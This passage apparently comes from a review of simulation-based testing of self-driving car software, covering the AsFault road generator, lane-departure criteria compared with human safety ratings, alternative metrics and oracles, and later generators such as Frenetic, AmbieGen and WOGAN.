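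The drives within one generation don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough computers could run all 25 at once. Müller estimates that this would reduce 34 hours to about 1.5. By the thesis's figures, it would be closer to 2.5 hours, because the hour or so of work outside the simulator would remain unless it also ran in parallel. The generations would still have to run in order, because each depends on the scores from the one before. Müller also suggests training a model to predict the result of a drive, so the program could skip some simulations.

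### Evolved suites repeat themselves

A suite with 47 episodes may reveal 47 different faults in the driving software, or one fault 47 times. Müller tried to estimate this from the variety of the roads. The measure sorts segments into groups, with straights in steps of 10 m of length and turns in steps of 15 degrees of angle and 5 m of pivot distance. It then looks at pairs of neighbouring segments, because the speed and position with which a car enters a turn depend on what came before. A suite's diversity is the share of all possible pairs that occur in it:

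$$\text{diversity}(S) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{T \in S} C_T\right|}{|C|}$$

Here $C_T$ is the set of pairs along the route of test $T$, and $C$ is the set of all possible pairs.

Random suites covered 0.3% of the pairs with either driver. Evolved suites of single roads covered 0.13% with the careful driver and 0.14% with the reckless one. The evolved suites also became less diverse over the generations, while the diversity of the random suites stayed level. Both differences were statistically significant.

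These percentages are small because $C$ is large. The limits on length, angle and pivot allow 187 groups of turns and 31 groups of straights, or 218 groups. That makes 47,524 ordered pairs, which doubles to 95,048 because the measure counts a pair at an intersection separately from a pair along the same road. A random suite of 25 roads therefore contained about 285 different pairs, or 11 per road, and an evolved suite of the same size contained about 124, or 5 per road. Even at 11 new pairs per road, a tester would need more than 4,000 roads to cover the pairs that don't involve an intersection.

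A search for difficult roads is bound to lose some diversity on this measure. If the driver fails mainly on sharp turns, an effective suite will contain many sharp turns and few gentle ones. The drop from 285 pairs to 124 shows the roads became more alike, but it doesn't show how many failures had the same cause.

Müller tried twice to restore the variety. The first attempt used a new fitness function, which multiplied the old distance by the test's uniqueness. Uniqueness was one minus the test's average similarity to the other tests in the suite. The similarity of two tests was their Jaccard index, the number of pairs they had in common divided by the number of pairs that occurred in either. The second attempt kept the new fitness function and raised the mutation rate to 100%, so that every new test received a random segment.

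| Evolved networks, careful driver | Episodes per suite (standard deviation) | Segment pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km map, distance only | 98.2 (11.2) | 0.13% |
| 2 km map, distance × uniqueness | 72.4 (9.9) | 0.16% |
| 2 km map, distance × uniqueness, 100% mutation | 75.6 (14.2) | 0.15% |
| 1 km map, distance only | 74.2 (15.0) | 0.06% |
| 1 km map, distance × uniqueness | 62.6 (6.2) | 0.07% |

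None of the gains in diversity was statistically significant, and all the suites remained far below the 0.3% of the random ones. The new fitness function had so little effect because the distance has no upper limit but the uniqueness can't exceed 1, so a large slide easily outweighs low uniqueness. For example, if two roads contain 12 pairs each and share 6, they have 18 different pairs between them, so their similarity is one third. A road that similar to every other road in the suite has a uniqueness of about 0.67. If a car slides 12 m from the lane centre on this road, the road's fitness is 8, while a completely new road on which the car drifts 3 m gets only 3. Müller proposes coarser groups and a distance score that stops at 1 when the car leaves the lane, but didn't test either.

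The thesis also reports no significant change in the number of episodes, but its own figures suggest there was one. On the 2 km map, the average fell from 98.2 to 72.4 when uniqueness became part of the score. With five runs on each side, a t-test on the reported averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.005. Müller used a rank test, which is less sensitive with so few runs. Rewarding uniqueness probably reduced the number of episodes by about a quarter, perhaps because the same failure was repeated less often or because the roads were easier.

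### The 2019 papers and a camera-based driver

The main paper on AsFault is *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation*, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser (2019) presented at ISSTA, a software testing conference. According to its abstract, they tested two driving systems, and AsFault was more efficient than random testing and caused up to twice as many lane departures. The thesis's increases of 65% and 77% for single roads are slightly below that best case.

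The abstract doesn't name the two systems. They were very probably BeamNG.AI and DeepDriving, because Müller wrote in 2018 that tests with DeepDriving were under way and that the results would appear later. DeepDriving, by Chen and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the car's situation from a camera image and a controller with fixed rules to set its steering and speed. Unlike BeamNG.AI, it doesn't know the road in advance. The shorter paper *AsFault* (2019), a tool demonstration at the software engineering conference ICSE, describes only one such test, in which the tool made an "artificial intelligence-based" driver leave the road. By then, Müller worked for the company that makes BeamNG.

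A bachelor's thesis from the same research group, *Comparing novelty search and multi-objective search for testing self-driving car software* (Fierbeck, 2019), gives more detailed numbers for DeepDriving. Fierbeck used AsFault to generate and check roads but replaced AsFault's fitness function. One method, borrowed from a program that designs tracks for racing games, rewarded each road for containing many kinds of bends and many different speeds. The other, novelty search, rewarded a suite for containing roads that differed from one another. As a baseline, Fierbeck used random suites and kept the one on which BeamNG.AI left the road most often. Each method ran 15 times for six hours, and DeepDriving then drove the resulting suites of ten roads.

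DeepDriving left the road 29 times per suite with the racing-game method, 24 times with random generation and 14 times with novelty search. Compared with random generation, seeking variety within each road therefore went with more failures, and seeking variety between roads went with fewer. Fierbeck explains that novelty search keeps easy roads in the suite because they differ from the hard ones. Müller's uniqueness score may have led to fewer episodes for a similar reason. The racing-game method may also have benefited from longer roads, since more segments leave room for more kinds of bends, but Fierbeck doesn't compare the lengths either.

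BeamNG.AI had failed most often in sharp turns with a nearby pivot, but DeepDriving failed most often in turns that Fierbeck calls short and wide, apparently meaning a nearby pivot and a small change of direction. With both search methods, more than a fifth of DeepDriving's failures occurred in right turns of this type. Less than 3% occurred in sharp right turns with a nearby pivot, and none in sharp left turns of the same kind, although the roads contained plenty of them. According to Fierbeck, DeepDriving slowed down for the sharp turns and sped up in the wide ones. A suite that AsFault evolved against one of these drivers could therefore be a poor test of the other.

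Fierbeck also found a defect in BeamNG.AI. On curves of one shape, it cut the corner and left the road even at 1 mph. Fierbeck drove ten such segments by hand, the slowest at 12 mph, and stayed on the road every time, so the curves were tight but drivable. It is unclear from the thesis whether the version Müller used in 2018 had the same defect. If it did, the search could have found such a curve early and copied it from road to road, with each copy adding another episode for the same fault.

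## Does leaving the lane mean that the driving was unsafe?

The out-of-bounds criterion is popular because a program can check it from the car's position and the shape of the road, without anyone judging how well the car drove. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues noted in 2026, when the criterion was still widely used, that finding a rule to decide automatically whether a drive was acceptable is otherwise an unsolved problem.

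Lane departures are also involved in a large share of traffic deaths. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, counts 18,348 deaths in roadway-departure crashes in 2024, or 47% of all US traffic deaths. In rural areas, the share was 63%. Officially, a roadway departure means that a vehicle crosses an edge line or centre line, or otherwise leaves the part of the road meant for traffic, which is close to the definition testers use.

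These figures show how often a fatal crash involves a departure. To treat a failed test as evidence of danger, a tester would need to know how often a departure leads to a crash, and that share must be far smaller. By NHTSA's figures, about one person dies in a roadway-departure crash for every 180 million miles driven. If cars strayed over a line only once every 1,000 miles, a guess for illustration, there would be about 180,000 crossings for each death.

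Whether a departure kills someone depends largely on what lies beyond the line. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Roadway Departure Strategic Plan* classifies deaths in roadway departure crashes from 2016 to 2018 by the most harmful event. Head-on collisions accounted for 27% of the deaths, rollovers for 25% and trees for 19%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, reports in *Fatality Facts 2024* that collisions with fixed objects caused 20% of US traffic deaths in 2024, and that 43% of the fixed-object deaths involved a tree. A standard generated road test has flat ground and no oncoming cars or trees.

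There are two more reasons not to apply the 47% directly to self-driving cars. In each of FHWA's three main groups, more than half of the deaths didn't occur on curves, while generated tests are mostly designed to find failures on curves. Human drivers also leave their lanes for reasons that don't apply to software, such as being drunk. About 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes that involved a drunk driver.

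### Errors in both directions

A car can drive dangerously without leaving its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* In BeamNG.tech, a car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In CARLA, a simulator with city streets and traffic lights, a car runs a red light. Both cars pass under the out-of-bounds criterion because they stay in their lanes. The second example is less certain, because the light may have turned red after the software had processed the scene.

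Birchler and colleagues attribute these false passes partly to the criterion being applied at a single moment, and suggest judging the drive over a longer window. That could help with the speed bump if the test also measured how hard the car hit it, but not with the red light, because the car's position in its lane contains no information about traffic lights.

Neither case could occur in a standard competition test, but a car can still drive unsafely and pass one. For example, it may weave from side to side within its lane or, if the tolerance is lenient, spend much of the drive in the oncoming lane.

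A harmless drive can also fail the test. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide, driving at 25 km/h, puts its outer wheels 20 cm over the edge of an empty road for half a second. About 11% of the car is outside, so it fails at an OOB tolerance of 0.10.

It is debatable whether the slow crossing is a false failure. The verdict is wrong if it is meant to predict injury, but it may be right if it is meant to show that the software can't reliably hold its lane, because the same error on a real road could take the car into a ditch or a cyclist. Most papers in this field treat "failed" and "unsafe" as the same thing, so readers can't tell which claim the verdict is supposed to support.

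### What people thought of the same drives

Birchler and colleagues suspected that the out-of-bounds criterion doesn't always match human judgement, and tested this with 50 people, 37 of them from computer science. Each person watched simulated drives in BeamNG.tech, first on a screen, then through a virtual reality headset from outside the car, and finally through the headset from the driver's seat. They then repeated the sequence in CARLA.

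Each round had a practice drive, a drive without obstacles and a drive with obstacles. People rated the last two drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe) and explained their ratings. At the end, they took the driver's seat in CARLA again, this time using keys to control the car's speed while the software kept steering.

The study reports each effect size as the probability that a randomly chosen rating from one group is higher than a randomly chosen rating from another, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means no difference.

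| Comparison | How often people rated the first as safer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Passing drives against failing drives | 66% | below 0.001 |
| Failing drives: without obstacles against with obstacles | 71% | below 0.001 |
| Passing drives: without obstacles against with obstacles | 56% | 0.06 |
| With speed control against without | 60% | 0.013 |
| On a screen against in virtual reality | 53% | 0.16 |

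People generally agreed with the criterion, since they rated passing drives as safer than failing ones. After a failing drive, one participant wrote that it felt "pretty unsafe" when the car went off the road in a curve. Another rated a drive onto the grass "unsafe" instead of "very unsafe" because nothing there posed a threat.

The results only partly supported the suspicion of a mismatch. If the criterion often passed dangerous drives, people would probably have rated passing drives much lower when there were obstacles, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The clear disagreement was among failing drives, which people rated much lower when there were obstacles because, according to their comments, the car hit something in many of these drives and got stuck or lost its tyres in some. The criterion records the same failure whether a car briefly touches the grass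 or is wrecked by hitting a post.

The comments support the concern about false passes in another way. In CARLA, several people complained that the car ignored stop signs. A lane-keeping test would never detect this, regardless of how those people rated the overall drive.

The p-values probably make these results look firmer than they are, because each person gave many ratings and the statistical test treats those ratings as independent. The study also used only three generated tests, one of them for practice. The drives with and without obstacles came from different tests, so road shape may explain some of the difference between them. In CARLA, the cars drove on the simulator's own town maps instead of the generated roads. The program used only the start and end points of road segments to set up these drives.

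Birchler and colleagues suggest that ratings rose with speed control because people distrust the software, but there are at least two other explanations. People used the keys to slow down before stop signs and a roundabout, so those drives may really have been safer. The drives with speed control also came last, when people already knew the route. One participant wrote, "I knew where the pain points are", and used that knowledge to correct the car.

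The study also reports that obstacles caused more discomfort when people could control the speed, but its own numbers don't show this. People rated the drive without obstacles as safer in 63% of comparisons with speed control and 64% without it.

### How real the simulations looked

The same participants commented on how realistic the simulators were. The researchers sorted 100 comments by topic, and some comments touched on more than one:

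| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the car, landscape and objects | 32 | 14 |
| Physical movement and crashes | 16 | 11 |
| Placement and number of objects | 11 | 14 |
| Feeling of being there | 16 | 2 |
| The road itself | 9 | 5 |
| Traffic rules and sensible driving | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

Participants liked the design of the cars and the view from the driver's seat, but one found the grass and the horizon unconvincing. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17% more realistic than older participants did.

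Birchler and colleagues conclude from the many comments about objects that lane keeping alone isn't enough for a realistic safety assessment. That is sensible, but the comments are weak evidence for it because they show what people noticed, not what makes a test accurate. A simulator can model tyre forces correctly even if its scenery looks unrealistic, and realistic scenery doesn't guarantee correct forces.

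### Which measurements agree with human ratings

Lane departure is one of many things a tester could measure. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) looked for better measures in research on human drivers, such as studies of people who are tired or using a phone. They screened 2,270 abstracts and extracted 126 metrics. They dropped the many that involved other vehicles, pedestrians, road signs or lane changes, because their simulator, from the online school Udacity, had only one car. They also dropped metrics that appeared only once in the literature or duplicated others, which left 26.

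They then filmed DAVE-2 on three simulated tracks, along with copies they had damaged by altering parts of the network. The damaged copies drove visibly worse. Sixty-three people with driving licences watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving from 1 to 5. Each person's set also included a clip of the car crashing or leaving the road, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't give it the lowest score.

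The researchers dropped two of the twelve questionnaires because the raters agreed too little, which left 96 clips. Agreement on most of the remaining questionnaires was only what statisticians call "fair". The researchers then compared the clips' average ratings with each of the 26 metrics using Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that people tended to rate the driving lower when the metric was higher.

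| Metric | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Greatest distance from the centre | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Average speed | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Average lateral position agreed best with the ratings overall. It accounts for about 41% of the variation in the average ratings (the square of its correlation is 0.41). Line crossings, the closest equivalent to the out-of-bounds criterion, came second. In this study, too, the field's usual criterion reflects something people notice, but a continuous measure agrees better with their ratings.

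AsFault's fitness function uses the greatest distance from the lane centre, which matched the ratings less closely than the average distance did on all three tracks. On the jungle track, a narrow and hilly road with tight curves, the greatest distance had almost no relation to the ratings. It could still be a suitable target for a search, because a search is meant to find single dangerous moments, whereas the raters judged a whole clip.

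Speed had little effect on the ratings, probably because the simulator kept it between 16 and 48 km/h. Speed could still matter at the 70 km/h that BeamNG.AI may reach in the competitions.

### Detecting bad drivers that stay in their lane

Jahangirova and colleagues also combined several metrics into an oracle. A drive passes a sector of road if every metric stays at or below its own threshold:

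$$O(x) = \big(m_1(x) \le t_1\big) \wedge \dots \wedge \big(m_n(x) \le t_n\big)$$

Here $m_1(x)$ is the first metric in sector $x$, and $t_1$ is its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds from the driving of an undamaged model. For example, if undamaged DAVE-2 never strays more than 0.8 m from the centre in any sector, the threshold is 0.8 m, and a damaged copy that strays 1.1 m sets off an alarm. The researchers could also allow a few false alarms for the undamaged model, which lowers the thresholds and makes the oracle more sensitive.

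They damaged DAVE-2 and a second network, Chauffeur, in 50 ways each. They then removed the 39 damaged versions that crashed or crossed a line, since those were easy to detect. The remaining 61 would have passed a strict lane-departure test on this track despite the damage. The researchers used DAVE-2 to set the thresholds and the 33 remaining damaged versions of Chauffeur for the test.

Among the best combinations of metrics, variation in braking and greatest distance from the centre together detected all 33 damaged drivers, with false alarms in 7% of sectors. A combination of seven metrics detected 24 of the 33 with no false alarms. Variation in braking alone detected one. The study didn't test lateral position alone, so it doesn't show how much the other metrics added.

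The 100% detection rate overstates how well the oracle separates damaged drivers from healthy ones, because it is counted differently from the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is the share of road sectors with a false alarm, out of 28 sectors judging by the study's percentages. A damaged driver counts as detected if it sets off an alarm in at least one sector. The oracle that detected all 33 damaged drivers also raised an alarm for the healthy Chauffeur in two sectors, so by the same rule it would have rejected the healthy driver too. An oracle that raised alarms at random in 7% of sectors would flag about 87% of drivers, whether healthy or damaged.

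The result with seven metrics doesn't have this problem, because the healthy driver set off no alarms. It is good evidence that a lane-departure test misses drivers that other measurements can detect. It doesn't show whether those 24 drivers were dangerous, since nobody rated most of them and none had crashed.

### Is perceived safety the right standard?

Both studies compare measurements with human opinion, partly because there is little else to compare them with. Simulated drives on an empty road cause no injuries, so there is no accident record. Human opinion also matters because people won't use a car that frightens them.

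People's safety ratings have serious weaknesses as a measure of danger. People can't see how close the tyres are to losing their grip, so a smooth drive through a bend at the limit of grip may feel fine. Ratings also varied widely for similar events. In one of Birchler and colleagues' CARLA drives, the car tended to hit the kerb at a roundabout. One participant called this drive "very unsafe" because the car crashed at the end, while another rated it "very safe" apart from a "weird roundabout interaction".

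The two studies also differ in that Birchler and colleagues asked about safety, while Jahangirova and colleagues asked about the quality of driving. A car that drives steadily 40 cm from the centre of an empty lane may look sloppy without being any more likely to crash. It is therefore unclear how much the strong result for average lateral position reflects safety.

A better standard would be the chance and severity of a crash if the same driving error happened in traffic. Neither study measured it. Their results support the weaker conclusion that people watching a drive tend to be bothered by lane departures.

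### What happens when developers optimise for a score

A criterion may work reasonably well for comparing existing driving software but stop working once developers train their software to do well on it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of current driving models that had learned by imitating human drivers with versions that developers had trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the software for higher scores.

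The main score in this comparison came from the first version of NAVSIM. It covers collisions, leaving the drivable area, progress, time to a possible collision and comfort, but not lane keeping. For the smaller version of the ReCogDrive model, this score rose from 0.863 to 0.905 after reinforcement learning. The model's lane-keeping score, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately, fell from 0.860 to 0.802. Its planned path also became much less smooth, and the variation in the path's changes of direction more than tripled.

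Developers optimised the second model in each of seven pairs for a score that leaves out lane keeping, and lane keeping got worse in six of the pairs. The exception was NoRD, whose score rose from 0.738 to 0.846 while its lane keeping improved slightly. NoRD had started from a much lower level, so it had more room to improve at everything.

Adding lane keeping to the score doesn't fully solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues applied the newer NAVSIM score, which includes lane keeping, to the same ReCogDrive plans, the total still rose after reinforcement learning because gains on other measures outweighed the loss in lane keeping.

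They also changed how the simulator turned a plan into motion. In one setting, a controller steered a simple model of a car along the planned path, which smoothed out sudden movements. In the other, the simulated car followed the plan exactly. Each planning model made a new plan every half second, so any difference in motion changed the situation it planned for next.

With the controller, reinforcement learning cut the Qwen-Drive model's road departures from 66 to 27 in 288 scenes. With exact playback, it raised them from 26 to 111. Whether the training seemed to help or harm therefore depended on a part of the simulator that is not visible in the final score. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed a similar reversal in their total scores, while NoRD and one other model improved in both settings.

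Zhu and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen-Drive's plans that may be part of the explanation. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the plans after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down half a second later. But when that moment came, the speed in the next plan was usually higher than the previous plan had predicted, by about 2.2 m/s on average. The car still arrived at junctions too fast, even though each plan looked cautious on its own.

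These models drive in real traffic scenes, not on generated roads, so the numbers don't apply to generated road tests. But a developer who trained a driving model to pass those tests would run the same risk.

### Criteria that take the situation into account

Two recent proposals try to judge a lane departure by its circumstances or consequences. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, start from the fact that good drivers sometimes leave the centre of their lane on purpose, for instance to get round an obstacle. Their system shows the scene to a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret both images and text. The model decides which of seven rules apply, and ordinary code then calculates how well the car followed them:

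$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

For each rule $m$, $s_m$ is the score from 0 to 1, $w_m$ is the rule's weight and $g_m$ is its relevance in this scene. Suppose all weights are equal and a car moves out of its lane to pass a parked van, scoring 0 for lane keeping and 1 for every other rule. If all seven rules apply, the total is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the model sets the relevance of lane keeping to 0, the total is 1.

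To train and test the system, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second pieces of real human driving, all from segments that had scored badly under existing rules. Human annotators considered only 15.3% of them to be driving failures. This suggests that rule-based scores produce many false failures. However, the rules also covered progress and comfort, so the figure isn't an error rate for lane departure.

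On a separate test set, the researchers measured how often a reasonable drive got a higher score than an unreasonable one. This happened 58% of the time with the newer NAVSIM score and 79% with DriveJudge, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours DriveJudge, because the test set contains only cases where the existing rules had given human drivers low scores, and because DriveJudge had learned from the same kind of human labels. GPT-5.4, which was not trained for this task and scored the drives directly, did no better than guessing, at 49%.

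The main advantage of the out-of-bounds criterion is that nobody has to judge the drive. DriveJudge loses that advantage, since a tester would have to trust the model not to rate a mistaken departure from the lane as acceptable. An empty generated road has nothing to steer around, so a car seldom has a good reason to leave the lane, and the model would add little.

A method that grades the consequences would be more useful there. *EPSM* (2025) proposes one for perception software, which detects lanes and objects but doesn't steer. If the software places the lane boundary too far into the oncoming lane, the score takes into account how fast the car would be going if it hit an oncoming vehicle.

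Testers could do something similar for generated roads without simulating any traffic. A program could use the car's recorded position and speed to calculate whether it would have hit an imaginary vehicle in the middle of the oncoming lane, and how hard. The slow car with two wheels on the grass would then get a much better grade than one that crossed the centre line at 70 km/h.

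## How do later generators find roads that make a car fail?

Most search-based testing of driving software varies the other traffic and leaves the road map fixed, as *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) points out. The generators that followed AsFault vary only the road. They differ mainly in how they represent a road as a list of numbers and how they choose the next list once they have some simulation results.

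### Writing a road down

The test framework takes points on a map as its input, so the most direct method is to let the search change those points. But almost all random lists of points produce invalid roads, because each point can land anywhere on the map and the road tends to double back, cross itself or turn too sharply. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) estimated that only 0.36% of random roads were valid, based on 5,000 roads of six points each on a 200 m by 200 m map. When roads were written as curvature values instead, 48% of random roads were valid.

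Curvature is the change of direction per metre of road, or one divided by the radius of the bend. To turn a list of curvature values $\kappa_i$ into a road, a program starts at some point with some heading $\theta_0$ and updates the heading after each step of length $\Delta s$:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i \,\Delta s$$

For example, a curvature of 0.05 per metre means a bend with a radius of 20 m. Over 15 m, this turns the road by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 radian, or about 43 degrees. If the road starts out heading north and bends right, the next point lies 13.6 m further north and 5.4 m further east. A curvature of −0.02 per metre over the next 15 m would turn the road back by 17 degrees. Researchers call this way of describing a road the Frenet representation, after the Frenet frame, which describes a curve from the position of something travelling along it.

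Peltomäki and colleagues allowed curvatures from −0.07 to 0.07. A curvature of 0.07 corresponds to a radius of 1/0.07, or 14.3 m, the tightest bend that the competition's validity check accepts. This limit excludes most overly sharp turns before the search begins. A road can still be invalid if it crosses itself or leaves the map, or if the spline bends more sharply between two points than the curvature values specify.

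A generator can also store the angle by which the road turns at each point. If the points are evenly spaced, this is equivalent to storing curvature, because the angle is the curvature multiplied by the spacing. With uneven spacing, the same angle can describe very different bends. A turn of 43 degrees is valid over 15 m, but over 5 m its radius is less than 7 m.

AmbieGen, a generator from Polytechnique Montréal, joins segments as AsFault does. It represents each road as a table with one column per segment, giving the segment's type (straight, left or right) and the length of a straight or the angle of a turn. In *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh (2022) give the example of a 15 m straight, right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, and a 5 m straight. These turns total 195 degrees, so the road ends up heading almost back the way it came.

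When a road is described by segments, angles or curvatures, a change near the start moves the rest of the road. If the first bend turns 10 degrees further, a point 100 m beyond it moves by about 17 m, possibly off the map. When a road is described by points on the map, moving one of them mostly affects the road nearby. DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, keeps changes local by storing control points and joining them with Catmull-Rom splines, in which each piece of the curve depends only on the four nearest points. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* uses Bézier curves, which bend towards their inner control points without passing through them.

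Besides using a good representation, generators have other ways to avoid invalid roads. AmbieGen gives them a fitness of zero, so they seldom survive. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes a generator that adjusts the road's points to make fewer roads invalid. A generator can also run the validity check itself and discard the roads that fail it, which takes time but no simulation. Peltomäki and colleagues' generator took 5.1 seconds on average to find each new road, and spent most of that time checking validity.

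### Genetic search after AsFault

Frenetic, which Castellano and colleagues entered in the 2021 competition, applies a genetic algorithm to curvature values. It starts with random roads of about 20 points, then alters the passing roads to explore new shapes and treats the failing ones differently. *Frenetic-lib* (2023) makes Frenetic's representation and search available as a library. Its operators include raising every curvature by 10 to 20% and replacing up to five values at random.

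When a road makes the car fail, Frenetic creates variants of it that will probably make the car fail too. It reverses the road, reverses the order of its curvatures, swaps its two halves, or mirrors it so that left bends become right bends. The variants differ from the original by most measures of shape, but many of them may expose the same weakness in the car.

Mirroring a road changes the test slightly because the car stays in the right-hand lane. If the middle of the road has a radius of 20 m and the lanes are 4 m wide, the car follows a radius of 18 m in a right bend and 22 m in a left one. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it can take the right bend at up to 43 km/h without sliding, and the left bend at up to 47 km/h.

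Deeper, by Moghadam and colleagues, uses DeepJanus's splines with several search methods. One is an evolution strategy in which parents and offspring compete for places in the next generation, so a good road survives until enough better ones appear. AsFault's search often lost good tests between generations. Another is particle swarm optimisation, which treats each road as a moving particle and updates its velocity $V$ and position $P$ at each step:

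$$V^{t+1} = wV^t + c_1r_1(P_{\text{best}} - P^t) + c_2r_2(G_{\text{best}} - P^t), \qquad P^{t+1} = P^t + V^{t+1}$$

Here $P_{\text{best}}$ is the best version of this road so far, $G_{\text{best}}$ is the best road anyone in the swarm has found, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers, and $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. Each road keeps some of its previous movement and also moves towards $P_{\text{best}}$ and $G_{\text{best}}$. In Moghadam and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy with competing parents found considerably more failures than the 2021 competition's entrants when the driving constraints were loose. All of the new methods found at least one failure in every experiment.

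### AmbieGen's two objectives and its cheap car

Unlike AsFault, AmbieGen scores roads without the simulator. In *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) replaced the simulated car with a few equations. The car they model goes straight while it is close to the centre of the lane and steers back when it strays too far. It slows down when it is off course and speeds up otherwise. A road's first score is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre.

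Scoring 100,000 roads this way took about 23 minutes, or 14 milliseconds per road. A full simulation takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025).

The simple car is a crude substitute for the simulated one. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned it by comparing the two cars' paths using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. The best settings still gave an average of 13.7 m, more than three lane widths. Part of that gap may come from recordings that stop when the simulated car leaves the lane, while the simple car drives on. Even so, the model is too inaccurate to predict whether a car will stray by one metre or two, and can at best separate difficult roads from easy ones.

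The second score is higher for more novel roads. With two scores, often no single road is best, so AmbieGen uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for several objectives. Suppose road A makes the car stray 4 m and has a novelty of 0.2, road B scores 3 m and 0.6, and road C scores 2.5 m and 0.5. B beats C on both scores, so C ranks lower. A and B rank equally because neither beats the other on both. NSGA-II fills the next generation with the roads that no other road beats on both scores, then with those that only these roads beat, and so on. Among roads of equal rank, it picks those whose scores differ most from the others'.

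In the 2022 experiments, novelty was the share of a road's segments that differed from its parent's. This rewarded change, but two siblings could differ from their parent in the same way and both score well. *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) describes a later version in which the score is a road's average difference from the five roads with the highest failure scores, so it no longer rewards copying a successful road.

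Humeniuk and colleagues compared AmbieGen with Frenetic and random search in 30 runs of two hours each, with BeamNG.AI as the driver and an out-of-bounds tolerance of 0.85. AmbieGen and Frenetic each found about 14 failures on average, and random search found 8 or 9. About 92% of AmbieGen's roads were valid, compared with 72% of Frenetic's.

For each road it sent to the simulator, the random search in this experiment scored about 5,090 random roads with the simple car and kept only the best one. AmbieGen used the same number of evaluations per search but sent about seven roads from each, so it simulated 138 valid roads per run, compared with 65 for random search. The car failed on roughly 10% of AmbieGen's valid roads and about 13% of those from random search. AmbieGen's advantage therefore came from supplying more roads in the same time rather than harder ones. A random search that kept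 its best seven roads might have come closer to AmbieGen's results.

AmbieGen's novelty score made the roads at the end of a search more varied than those from a version without the score, and no easier to drive. But the failures AmbieGen found in the simulator were no more varied than those found by Frenetic or random search.

Humeniuk and colleagues also tried guiding AmbieGen with the full simulator. This version found fewer failures than any of the others, probably because a genetic algorithm needs many generations and two hours of simulation allow only a few.

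### Training a network during the test

WOGAN, by Peltomäki and colleagues, learns what a difficult road looks like while it tests the driver, instead of using rules for crossing or mutating roads. It is named after the Wasserstein generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks, a generator and a critic. The generator turns random numbers into roads, in this case ten numbers into five curvature values. The critic learns to distinguish the generator's roads from real examples, and training adjusts the generator until the critic has difficulty doing so. Training tries to reduce the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to reshape one set of roads into the other. Using this distance lowers the risk that the generator produces the same road over and over.

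This kind of network usually needs a large set of examples, and there are none when a test begins. WOGAN builds its own in a loop:

1. It simulates 60 random roads and records the greatest share of the car's area that was outside the lane on each.
2. It trains a third network, the analyser, to predict this share from the road's curvatures.
3. It trains the generator and critic on a sample of the roads so far, favouring those with high shares. The preference gets stronger as the test goes on, so the search explores more at the beginning.
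4. It generates candidate roads, discards the invalid ones, and simulates the first one whose predicted share reaches a target. The target starts at 1 and falls by 5% with each attempt, so the search doesn't wait forever for a perfect road.
5. It adds the result to its examples and returns to step 2.

Peltomäki and colleagues ran WOGAN, Frenetic and random search 20 times each for two hours against BeamNG.AI without a speed limit. They counted a failure when more than 95% of the car left the lane.

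| Average per run | Random | WOGAN | Frenetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads simulated | 338 | 254 | 201 |
| Failing roads | 8.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 |
| Failing share of simulated roads | 2.6% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Greatest share of the car outside, last 80% of roads | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Diversity of failing roads | 16.4 | 11.5 | 16.9 |

WOGAN found about ten more failures than Frenetic, but more than half of that lead came from simulating more roads. WOGAN's roads have only six points, 15 m apart, so the car finishes each one sooner. If Frenetic had also simulated 254 roads, at its own failure rate, it would have found about 27 failures.

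Frenetic might have come first with a more ordinary tolerance, because the car went further out of its lane on Frenetic's roads on average, even though it crossed the 95% threshold on fewer of them. WOGAN's failures were also about 30% less diverse than those from random search, so its generator did concentrate on certain kinds of road.

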